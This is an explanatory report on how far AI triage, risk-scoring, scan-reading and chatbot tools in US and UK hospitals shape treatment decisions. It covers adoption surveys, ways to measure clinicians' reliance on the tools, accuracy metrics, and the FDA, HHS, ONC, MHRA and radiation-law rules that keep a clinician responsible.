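# AI tools for diagnosis and triage in US and UK hospitals, and how far they determine treatment

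## What does it mean for software to determine a treatment decision?

Hospitals in the United States and the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in ordinary care. Some programs estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, others look for disease on scans, and doctors can now also ask a chatbot about a case. All of these tools count as AI because they learned from data how to classify, score, rank or describe a patient's case, rather than following rules written by hand. Their output usually goes to a nurse or doctor who is free to ignore it. Whether the software determined the treatment then depends on what that person would have done without it, which a patient's record does not normally show.

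### Where software enters a patient's care

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman arrives at an American emergency department feverish, confused and weak in one arm. A triage nurse, who sorts new arrivals by urgency, gives her an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Software may already have suggested a level based on her pulse, blood pressure and complaint. Once her blood results are in the electronic record, another program combines them with her vital signs to estimate her risk of having or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If this risk score crosses a set threshold, the program alerts staff. Image software detects signs of a blocked artery in her brain scan and moves the scan up the radiologist's reading list. The doctor asks a chatbot which antibiotic suits the patient's poor kidney function, then prescribes one.

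Any of these four outputs might have changed her treatment, but possibly none did, because a competent nurse would have treated a confused, feverish patient as urgent anyway.

The tools in her story fall into three kinds. Risk scores work from the patient's record, and they depend heavily on their route to staff, because a number in a database does nothing until somebody sees it. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed reports of such scores in live use and found five routes:

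- a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before going on, the most common form of alert
- a figure on a chart or dashboard, which interrupts nobody and is easy to miss
- a worklist of the patients at highest risk
- a link to a ready-made set of orders, such as the standard tests and drugs for sepsis
- a page or message to a particular team

The recipient may be a bedside nurse, a doctor, a pharmacist or a rapid response team. Amusa and colleagues also found that published reports often leave out the threshold, the update interval and the look of the screen, so readers often cannot tell what staff saw.

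Image analysis tools process scans and photographs. They may mark the image, assign it a category, change its place in the reading queue or send a message to a specialist's phone. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, gives the simple case of a tool that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant while the clinician looks at both the label and the original photograph.

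Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text. Doctors see their output as an answer to a typed question or as a draft to edit. That output has no threshold and often no single recommendation, so it is harder to record whether anyone followed it.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review of 54 randomised trials, divides the tools in much the same way. Image-type tools consistently improved diagnostic accuracy across 17 trials, while predictive tools had mixed results across 15 trials, depending on how they fitted into staff's work. Conversational tools did best, particularly in helping people manage chronic disease, change habits and keep taking their medicines. Those results are weak evidence about treatment decisions by hospital doctors, such as which antibiotic to prescribe.

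### Four degrees of influence

The same kind of tool can influence treatment more in one hospital than in another. A program that reads scans might offer a second opinion in one hospital and clear patients without a clinician's review in another. This section therefore distinguishes four degrees of influence.

| Degree | What the software does | What clinicians still do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
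| Advises | Gives a score, label or answer to someone who is already deciding | Decide every case | A doctor reads a chatbot's list of antibiotics before prescribing |
| Prompts or reorders | Interrupts staff, or changes which patient or scan they see first | Decide every case, at a time or in an order that the software has altered | A suspicious brain scan moves to the top of the reading list |
| Replaces a check | Stands in for one of several people who would each have looked | Carry out the remaining checks | One specialist, instead of two, reads a breast X-ray |
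| Acts alone | Moves a patient along or out of a care pathway | Review no individual case | A chest X-ray classed as normal leaves the queue unread |

The degrees mainly indicate who could still catch a mistake, and are a poorer guide to how many decisions change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that a nominally advisory recommendation has real influence when clinicians routinely defer to it or when the institution makes it difficult to depart from. Reordering a queue also affects patients for whom no alert fired, because they move down when others are placed ahead of them.

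Official scales classify software differently. American doctors bill using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's coding panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a clinically meaningful score or category. Autonomous software produces its own interpretation with no clinician involved at that moment, and has three levels. At Level I, a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

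The term "autonomous" is easy to misread because Level I software counts as autonomous for billing even though a clinician decides every case. The table above therefore lists it as only advising. The taxonomy was designed only to describe the machine's work relative to the physician's so that coding and payment can reflect both, as Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. The coding panel has accepted 43 codes under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. That figure counts billable services and doesn't measure how often doctors use them.

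The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents a framework in which the risk category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software's output informs care, drives it, or itself treats or diagnoses. Both this scale and the AMA's classify a product by its role and do not measure how staff use it in practice.

### Why agreement is not influence

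Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a triage tool and finds that their final choice matches the output in 80 of 100 cases. An agreement of 80% sounds like software running the department. But suppose too that in 72 of those cases the nurses would have chosen the same level unaided. The tool then changed 8 decisions, and its influence is 8%. (This assumes that the output drove nobody away from an answer they would otherwise have given.)

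Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the distinction a formal basis. They define reliance only over cases in which the person's own choice differs from the software's, because where the two coincide there is nothing to follow:

reliance = Pr(final choice = software's choice | software's choice ≠ person's own choice)

In the triage example, the two differ in 28 cases. The nurses switched in 8 of these and held to their own decision in 20, so reliance is 8/28, or about 29%. The figures of 80%, 8% and 29% are all correct for the same department, so someone writing a press release could choose whichever suited them.

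These figures don't show whether the 8 changes were good ones. A doctor may accept about the right share of suggestions and still do harm by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues separate this failure from relying on the software too much or too little overall, and they measure both by the losses the errors cause rather than by the number of errors.

Software can also agree with a clinician because it has followed the clinician's judgement. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, a chatbot gave clinicians either a first opinion, before it had their diagnoses, or a second opinion afterwards. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the chatbot's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of the first-opinion cases and 48% of the second-opinion cases. Much of the agreement in the second-opinion cases probably came from the chatbot repeating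 the clinician's diagnoses.

### Which measurements come close to influence

The cleanest way to learn what people would have done without the software is to randomize, case by case, whether they see its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out this design. Any systematic difference between the two groups of cases then comes from showing the recommendation, provided that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human's decision.

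This comparison shows only the net change. If 5 of the 8 changed triage decisions moved patients up to urgent and 3 moved patients down, the share of urgent patients would differ by 2 in 100.

Recording each clinician's decision before and after the software's output appears shows changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used this method in a web-based experiment with dermatologists. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the software was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the software was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 and abandoned it in 82. These 221 changes produced a net gain of 57 correct decisions.

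The weakness of this method is that doctors on a ward do not usually commit to an answer before they look at the screen, and doing so may make them less willing to change it. Most of the research was done in artificial settings. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only 2 in real clinical settings. Of the 18 that measured what clinicians did, 8 used agreement as the measure and 7 used switching. Two of those 7 dealt with quantities such as doses, where a doctor can move part of the way towards the suggestion. For example, a doctor who meant to give 10 units, saw a suggestion of 20 and gave 12 has moved a fifth of the way.

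Asking people whether AI influences them provides weaker evidence. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who specialise in interpreting images indicated in only two instances (1.1%) that the AI's feedback would change their mind. Their answers may be accurate, but they are predictions of their own behaviour. General surveys of staff opinion are even less direct evidence of how AI affects decisions.

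Hospital computers log overrides, which are clinicians' decisions that depart from the software's output, but counts of them can mislead about how far software determines treatment. A doctor may recheck a dose because of an alert and then dismiss it, so an override can hide the software's influence. Counting accepted alerts can overstate that influence, because some doctors were already going to do what the alert advised. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, published in 2017, cites override rates of 49–96% for alerts in ordering systems and adds that overrides are frequently justified. Those alerts mostly concern problems such as drug interactions and allergies, so the range does not directly measure overrides of AI tools. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a South Korean emergency department,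 reports that its data could not show whether overrides were appropriate or what happened to the patients.

### How accurate is the output?

How much influence software should have over treatment depends partly on how often it is right, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypothetical patients are ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a tool flags. At 60% sensitivity, it flags 30 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag. At 90% specificity, it correctly leaves 855 unflagged and raises 95 false alarms. The tool therefore flags 125 patients in total, of whom 30 are ill. The share of flagged patients who are ill, here 24%, is called the positive predictive value.

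In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider the predictive value more clinically relevant than sensitivity or specificity, because a nurse who receives an alert knows that the patient is flagged but not yet whether the patient is ill. The predictive value also depends on the setting. If the same tool is used on a ward where 200 in 1,000 patients are ill, the value rises to 60%, with 120 true alarms and 80 false ones. Accuracy is misleading here, because the tool is right about 88.5% of the original 1,000 patients, while a rule that calls everyone well is right about 95%.

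Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues consider the choice of threshold a medical one that cannot be made statistically. Intervening whenever the estimated risk reaches 10%, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 ill patients with each of the 950 well ones gives 47,500 pairs, and AUROC is the share of these in which the ill patient has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, but they say that no value of it makes a tool useful. Their example is a model for ovarian cancer with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave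 the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the new estimates would steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from the surgery she needs.

### What the main study designs can show

Researchers can calculate all of these accuracy figures from old records, without involving clinicians. To learn how a tool affects care, they have to study staff using it. The cheapest way is a before-and-after study, which compares patients from the year after an alert is switched on with patients from the year before. *How to study improvement interventions* points out that this design cannot separate the effect of the alert from improvement that was already happening.

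Care often improves during a programme for reasons unrelated to it. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this the "rising tide" and give examples that predate hospital AI. During a British hospital safety programme, nurses' observations of patients on general wards improved markedly, but they improved just as fast in the comparison hospitals. Stays became shorter at a Boston hospital that standardised care around surgery, but the decline had begun before the scheme started, and stays also fell at neighbouring hospitals without it. Anyone who looked only at the hospitals with the programmes would have credited the programmes with all of the improvement. Similarly, a hospital worried about sepsis may retrain its nurses as well as buy a sepsis alert, which would make it hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to the alert.

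Comparison hospitals help with this if they are comparable. Randomisation helps more because it assigns the tool by chance. Randomising individual patients is awkward with alerts, because a nurse who learns something from one patient's alert will apply it to others, so researchers may randomise whole wards or hospitals. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) describes a design in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. If there are only a few wards, early and late starters may still differ, and researchers may have to adjust for that in the analysis.

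Even a good trial tests the software together with the staffing and procedures that come with it. With one sepsis alert in Amusa and colleagues' review, nurses could call a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside, and the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours. That was a before-and-after result, but randomising the whole arrangement would not have separated the effect of the software from that of the extra people either. To isolate the effect of the software's score, a trial would have to give both groups the same team but provide the score for only one.

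Null results also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues point out that when a whole health system is improving, the comparison hospitals improve too, which makes a difference harder to detect. A tool that showed no benefit there might still help in a hospital where care was not already improving.

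## How many hospitals use these tools, and for what?

Most American hospitals and most British radiology departments now have at least one AI tool. The headline figures are similar, but the main American survey covers risk scores and other predictions in patients' electronic records, while the main British one covers AI used on scans. Neither survey measures how often a tool changed a patient's care.

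### Predictive AI in American hospitals

The best US figures come from a yearly technology survey that the American Hospital Association runs with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

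The 71% of hospitals counted as using "predictive AI" may include some that use no machine learning, because the survey question also covered older statistical models such as APACHE IV, which estimates how likely an intensive care patient is to die. Chang and colleagues do not separate these hospitals from those that use machine learning.

The survey went to non-federal general, children's and cancer hospitals, so it leaves out veterans' hospitals. About half of them (51%) replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the replies to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting cannot help if hospitals keen on technology were more likely to reply. They also excluded hospitals that didn't know whether they had such models. The answer options changed between the two years, so the level of about 70% is probably more reliable than the five-point rise.

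Adoption varies widely between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Use was also higher in the largest hospitals (96%) than in those with fewer than 100 beds (59%), and higher among customers of the leading supplier of electronic records (90%) than among other hospitals (50%). These groups overlap, since big hospitals often belong to systems, and the brief does not estimate which characteristic matters most. Convenience may partly explain the differences, since 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their records supplier.

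### Clinical and administrative uses

The 2023 and 2024 columns in the table below show the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for each purpose. Hospitals could report more than one use. The last column estimates the share of all hospitals by multiplying the 2024 figure by 71%.

| Use | 2023 | 2024 | All hospitals, 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls | 92% | about 92% | 65% |
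| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 78% | 87% | 62% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% |
| Monitoring health, for example through wearable devices | 34% | 33% | 23% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | 43% |

Use of AI for billing and scheduling grew fastest, while the uses closest to a treatment decision barely grew. Headline figures for hospitals "using AI" count hospitals that automate their invoices. That probably hasn't distorted the 71% figure much, because nearly all the hospitals behind it also predicted inpatients' risks. But it does distort claims about growth, because a hospital that added a billing model to its existing sepsis score in 2024 increased its use of AI without using any more of it in patient care.

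The treatment row may also include tools that don't suggest a treatment. The survey's example of recommending treatments was a tool that identifies similar patients and their outcomes, which could mean only showing a doctor how past patients fared, without suggesting a drug or procedure. Of hospitals with models from their records supplier, 53% reported using models to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of hospitals that relied only on other sources.

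### Whether hospitals check their tools

A risk score's predictive value changes with the setting, so a hospital that buys one has good reason to test it on its own patients. In 2024, according to Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had used local data to check at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 74% had done the same for bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group than another. 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few models after putting them into use.

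Those figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The shares that had checked all or most of their models were lower, at 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring after introduction. The shares for accuracy and bias had risen from 63% and 44% in 2023.

Very few hospitals said they had checked nothing, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. That is a little worrying, since the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Yet two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force specifically responsible for evaluating predictive models, and only 3% had nobody responsible.

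Independent hospitals are less likely than those in larger systems to have these tools, and also less likely to test the ones they have. In one breakdown, 41% of independent hospitals had evaluated accuracy, compared with 76% of those in larger systems. These figures appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

"Local data" could come from anywhere in the same health system, so a small hospital might count a test done at a large one, where patients may be sicker. The survey also did not cover the results of the checks or whether any hospital had switched off a tool that performed badly.

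### Generative AI and newer surveys

The same 2024 survey covered generative AI, which produces text or other content and includes large language models. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% had generative AI built into their electronic records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an analysis in *JAMA Network Open*. The "half" in the headline includes the hospitals that only planned to add it.

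The figure covers what a hospital has installed in its records system. It would leave out a doctor's use of a chatbot on her own phone, and would include a hospital that uses generative AI only for paperwork.

These numbers are two years old, which is a long time for this technology. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the AI questions in its latest survey form, but no results from the 2025 or 2026 rounds appear to be public yet.

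Commercial surveys are more recent but harder to interpret. *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) describes a survey of executives at 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. It found that 75% of systems were using at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. The 2025 figure is lower than the federal figure for 2024, and it seems unlikely that hospitals removed their tools in between. The survey counted health systems rather than hospitals and included any AI application, so its figures cannot extend the federal series.

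### Authorised devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may legally sell in the United States. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026:

- radiology: 1,230
- cardiovascular: 154
- neurology: 76
- anaesthesiology: 30
- gastroenterology and urology: 27
- haematology: 22
- all other specialties: 75

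Radiology's share, about 76%, reflects how the FDA sorts devices as well as what companies build. The FDA lists each device under the specialty of the panel responsible for it. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) points out that emergency doctors or neurologists may be the people who act on a triage tool listed under radiology. The category also includes dental imaging and software for planning radiotherapy. In the paper's analysis of the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, radiology's share fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

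The total overstates the number of different products, because an updated version with a new authorisation gets a new entry. The list also leaves out a good deal, and the FDA described it as not comprehensive at launch. It excludes software outside device regulation, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a software company's press release about a peer-reviewed study. Half of the hospitals with predictive AI in the federal survey used models they had built themselves, which may never appear on a list of products for sale. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI, although nearly a third of hospitals had generative AI tools in their records systems in 2024.

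The main limitation is that "authorization is not adoption" (Lee and Youn), so an authorised device may have no customers. Authorisation also doesn't show that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for studies of the devices on the market by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed trials that didn't name the product, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way.

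### Radiology departments and cancer centres in the UK

British figures on scan software are unusually complete because the head of every radiology department replied to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. It found that 75% of departments were using AI. The College's June 2026 summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, gives the 2024 figure as 69%.

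The most common use was interpreting images, with 58% of departments using software to point out features of interest to the radiologist. Another 17% had AI but did not use it to interpret scans. AI helped produce the images in 41% of departments, though this may be an undercount because the software is often built into the scanner and staff may not notice it. In 26%, AI sorted scans by urgency. Administrative uses were much rarer than in American hospitals, with 13% of departments using AI for staff rotas, 12% for referrals and appointments, and 11% for drafting reports.

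Department heads reported little effect on their workload. Among those with AI for interpreting images, 13% said it had reduced the work and 15% said it had increased it. These figures don't measure influence on treatment, since a tool that finds an extra tumour affects a patient's treatment even if it slows the radiologist down. But radiologists can also spend extra time on outputs that turn out to be useless. One radiologist, whose department still counts as a user, told the college that checking the AI slowed down stroke reporting and that its answer was often wrong.

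Cancer centres are further along, with 81% using AI, up from 63% a year earlier, according to the college's summary. They use it mostly to outline tumours and organs on scans before radiotherapy. These outlines show where the radiation should go, so the software helps produce the treatment plan. An oncologist checks each outline, but the figures do not include how many are redrawn.

Over 80% of the radiology replies came from England, so the UK average mostly reflects England. In Scotland, 38% of health boards, the regional bodies that run hospitals, were using AI in radiology. With only 14 boards, one more or one fewer would change that figure by about seven points. Every hospital in Northern Ireland was using AI for something, but no department head there reported any effect on workload. The census gives no AI figure for Wales.

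### The chest X-ray rollout in England

England also has a national programme for AI tools for chest X-rays. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, a UK government announcement from June 2026, states that these tools are available in half of England's NHS trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals. The government has committed £20 million to bring them to every trust by 2029. The NHS takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, so these could become some of the most heavily used AI tools in British medicine.

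In the same announcement, the government claims that over 4 million patients have already had a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear because of AI. This claim is much less well supported than the count of trusts. The government gives no period for the 4 million and doesn't explain how it knows that each patient's result came sooner. As support, it says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". But an average for all scans would normally be shorter than the time for the hardest ones, with or without AI. The 4 million may be closer to the number of patients whose X-rays the software analysed.

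### From hospitals to decisions

The survey counts a hospital as a user whether its software runs on every inpatient or in one clinic one day a week. Suppose a hospital calculates a sepsis score for all 20,000 patients it admits in a year. The score triggers alerts for 1,000 patients, 900 of whom staff were already treating for sepsis. If the alerts changed treatment for all of the other 100, the tool affected 0.5% of admissions. The survey would count this hospital as a user even if the alerts had changed nothing.

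Counting hospitals can also understate how many patients are in hospitals with these tools, because a 20-bed rural hospital counts as much as an 800-bed city hospital. Chang and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. If the small, medium and large hospitals in their 2024 sample averaged 50, 220 and 600 beds (invented but plausible numbers), about 84% of the beds would be in hospitals with predictive AI. A typical American inpatient's chance of being in such a hospital is therefore probably higher than 71%, though staff may never look at the patient's score.

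None of these surveys counts the patients the software scored, the alerts it sent, the scans it moved up a list or the decisions staff changed because of it. The American survey has no category for reading scans, so it cannot show how many hospitals use the radiology devices that make up most of the FDA's list. The British census covers only radiology and cancer departments, and neither the NHS nor the government appears to publish a national count of hospitals with AI sepsis alerts, emergency triage tools or chatbots for doctors.

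## What do the law and professional rules require of the human in charge?

American and British rules formally leave the decision to a clinician. They treat most hospital AI as advice to a professional, who stays responsible for the patient even if the advice is bad. The rules differ in how much the software's maker or the hospital must do to help that professional judge the advice, and some of these requirements in the US stop applying at the end of 2026.

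### When US software counts as a medical device

The FDA can require a company to submit software for review before selling it, but only if the software is legally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, software must meet four conditions to qualify:

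- It does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it.

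Because of the condition on images, the FDA regulates scan-reading tools even if a radiologist carefully checks their output. For tools that work from the patient's record, the condition on independent review is the most relevant to who is supposed to decide.

To meet it, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and any that were missing. For a ranked list of cancer drugs, the maker would identify the clinical studies behind the ranking and show which ones best matched the patient. If the closest study excluded people with kidney disease, a doctor whose patient has it would have a reason to overrule the list.

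The FDA believes software for urgent decisions cannot meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to get worse when people must act fast. Software that alerts doctors to sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device, even though the doctor makes the decision.

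The condition depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a product does not become a medical device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation. The FDA says some makers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask them in its guidance to show that doctors on a busy ward actually review the explanation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

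The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease made the software a device, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA now applies "enforcement discretion", which means it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could enforce the rules again without a new law.

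The agency's own examples show where it draws the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
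| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

Three of these pairs differ in urgency, and the antibiotic tools differ in the type of data they use. The boundary is still unclear. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say how far ahead a tool must predict heart problems to avoid review, so a maker cannot tell whether a week is enough.

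The sepsis alert for the feverish 70-year-old in the first section and the software that read her brain scan are both devices. The chatbot that suggested an antibiotic resembles a tool the FDA now doesn't regulate, except that her doctor must act quickly because she may have sepsis. Whether the FDA would regulate the chatbot probably depends on whether its maker intended it for emergencies, which a doctor using it at the bedside is unlikely to know.

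Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as a helpful clarification, not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation, made without seeking public comment, and worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Covington seems closer to the truth for emergency care, because urgent alerts are still regulated as devices, but the change is substantial for less urgent decisions. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has less to remind her that there are alternatives, and the FDA now also accepts more general explanations of how the software reached that recommendation.

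### What scan-triage software may not do

A separate federal regulation covers software that moves urgent scans forward for review. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) created this class after a request from the company Viz.ai for its ContaCT software. Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the software may notify chosen clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting, but it does not mark or point to anything on the image or remove scans from the reading queue. The normal reading process continues alongside it and "remains the default option for all cases".

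FDA's class for triage and notification software covers tools that reorder a queue of scans. A product that ruled scans normal without anyone reading them would need a different authorisation. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these tools states that they provide no information from the image analysis beyond the triage or notification.

The FDA's list of risks for triage software includes doctors using a notification as a diagnosis, and other patients' scans waiting longer because flagged ones go first. To reduce these risks, the FDA requires testing before sale and detailed labelling, including instructions on training. Makers must show that the triage is effective, for example through a shorter time to review, but they do not have to prove that patients do better. Labelling also cannot stop a tired doctor from assuming that a scan is clear because the software did not flag it.

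Software that marks and describes findings belongs to a different class. Its makers must show that the intended readers perform better with its help, and the regulation states that the software is not a replacement for a clinician's complete review or judgement.

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai sought a conditional exemption for several of these classes from 510(k) premarket review, which checks that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance and the limits of monitoring products after sale.

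Although the FDA relies on clinicians to review each output, it rejected the petition's argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made the software less safe, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. When software flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether it is right without a biopsy. For other patients, this may become clear only after a wrong diagnosis has caused harm.

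### American rules on bias and disclosure

The US health department's rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". It does not ban tools that use these characteristics as inputs, but hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find such tools and reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the rule covers paper checklists as well as AI, but not tools for scheduling or staffing.

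Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, and the duty remains in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the ruling affected only the provisions on gender identity. The American College of Radiology warned that HHS's enforcement intentions had become less clear after the department reorganised and took several compliance resources offline.

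US hospitals are losing a source of information about their AI tools. A federal rule finalised in 2023 required makers of certified electronic record systems to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, covering how they had built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A new final rule from ONC, the government's health IT office, drops this requirement: *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. It also drops the requirement for makers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January.

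ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but the part of its plan that survived matters for anyone trying to check a risk score. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that makers may still owe hospitals information under contracts, FDA requirements or non-discrimination law. A large health system can write disclosure into its contract, but a small independent hospital, which is already less likely to test its tools, probably has less bargaining power.

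A few states regulate the clinician's use of AI directly. Texas allows practitioners to use it for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they act within their licence, review the records it creates and tell patients about it. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages to patients that generative AI has written, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review or a test of its quality. (California and some other states also restrict insurers' algorithms, which raise different problems.)

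### The British rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in the UK. Devices in Great Britain fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The maker of an ordinary class I product declares that it meets the rules, while products in higher classes need an independent assessment. Some diagnostic software can still enter the market in class I, but the MHRA has said it plans to move many of these products to higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, including how to divide responsibility between makers, hospitals and clinicians.

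The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. It can conditionally recommend a promising product, which lets hospitals use it while they collect the evidence that NICE found missing. In 2025, NICE conditionally recommended several tools that help staff find fractures on X-rays. Hospitals may decline to use these tools, and the recommendation does not allow the tools to replace the professional.

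Radiation law provides the strongest guarantee of a human decision on X-rays and CT scans. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. Whoever does this must be suitably trained and authorised by the employer. Software cannot hold that role, so a hospital that cleared an X-ray using software alone would have to explain who had evaluated it. The regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. A few words in the notes may be enough to meet the evaluation requirement.

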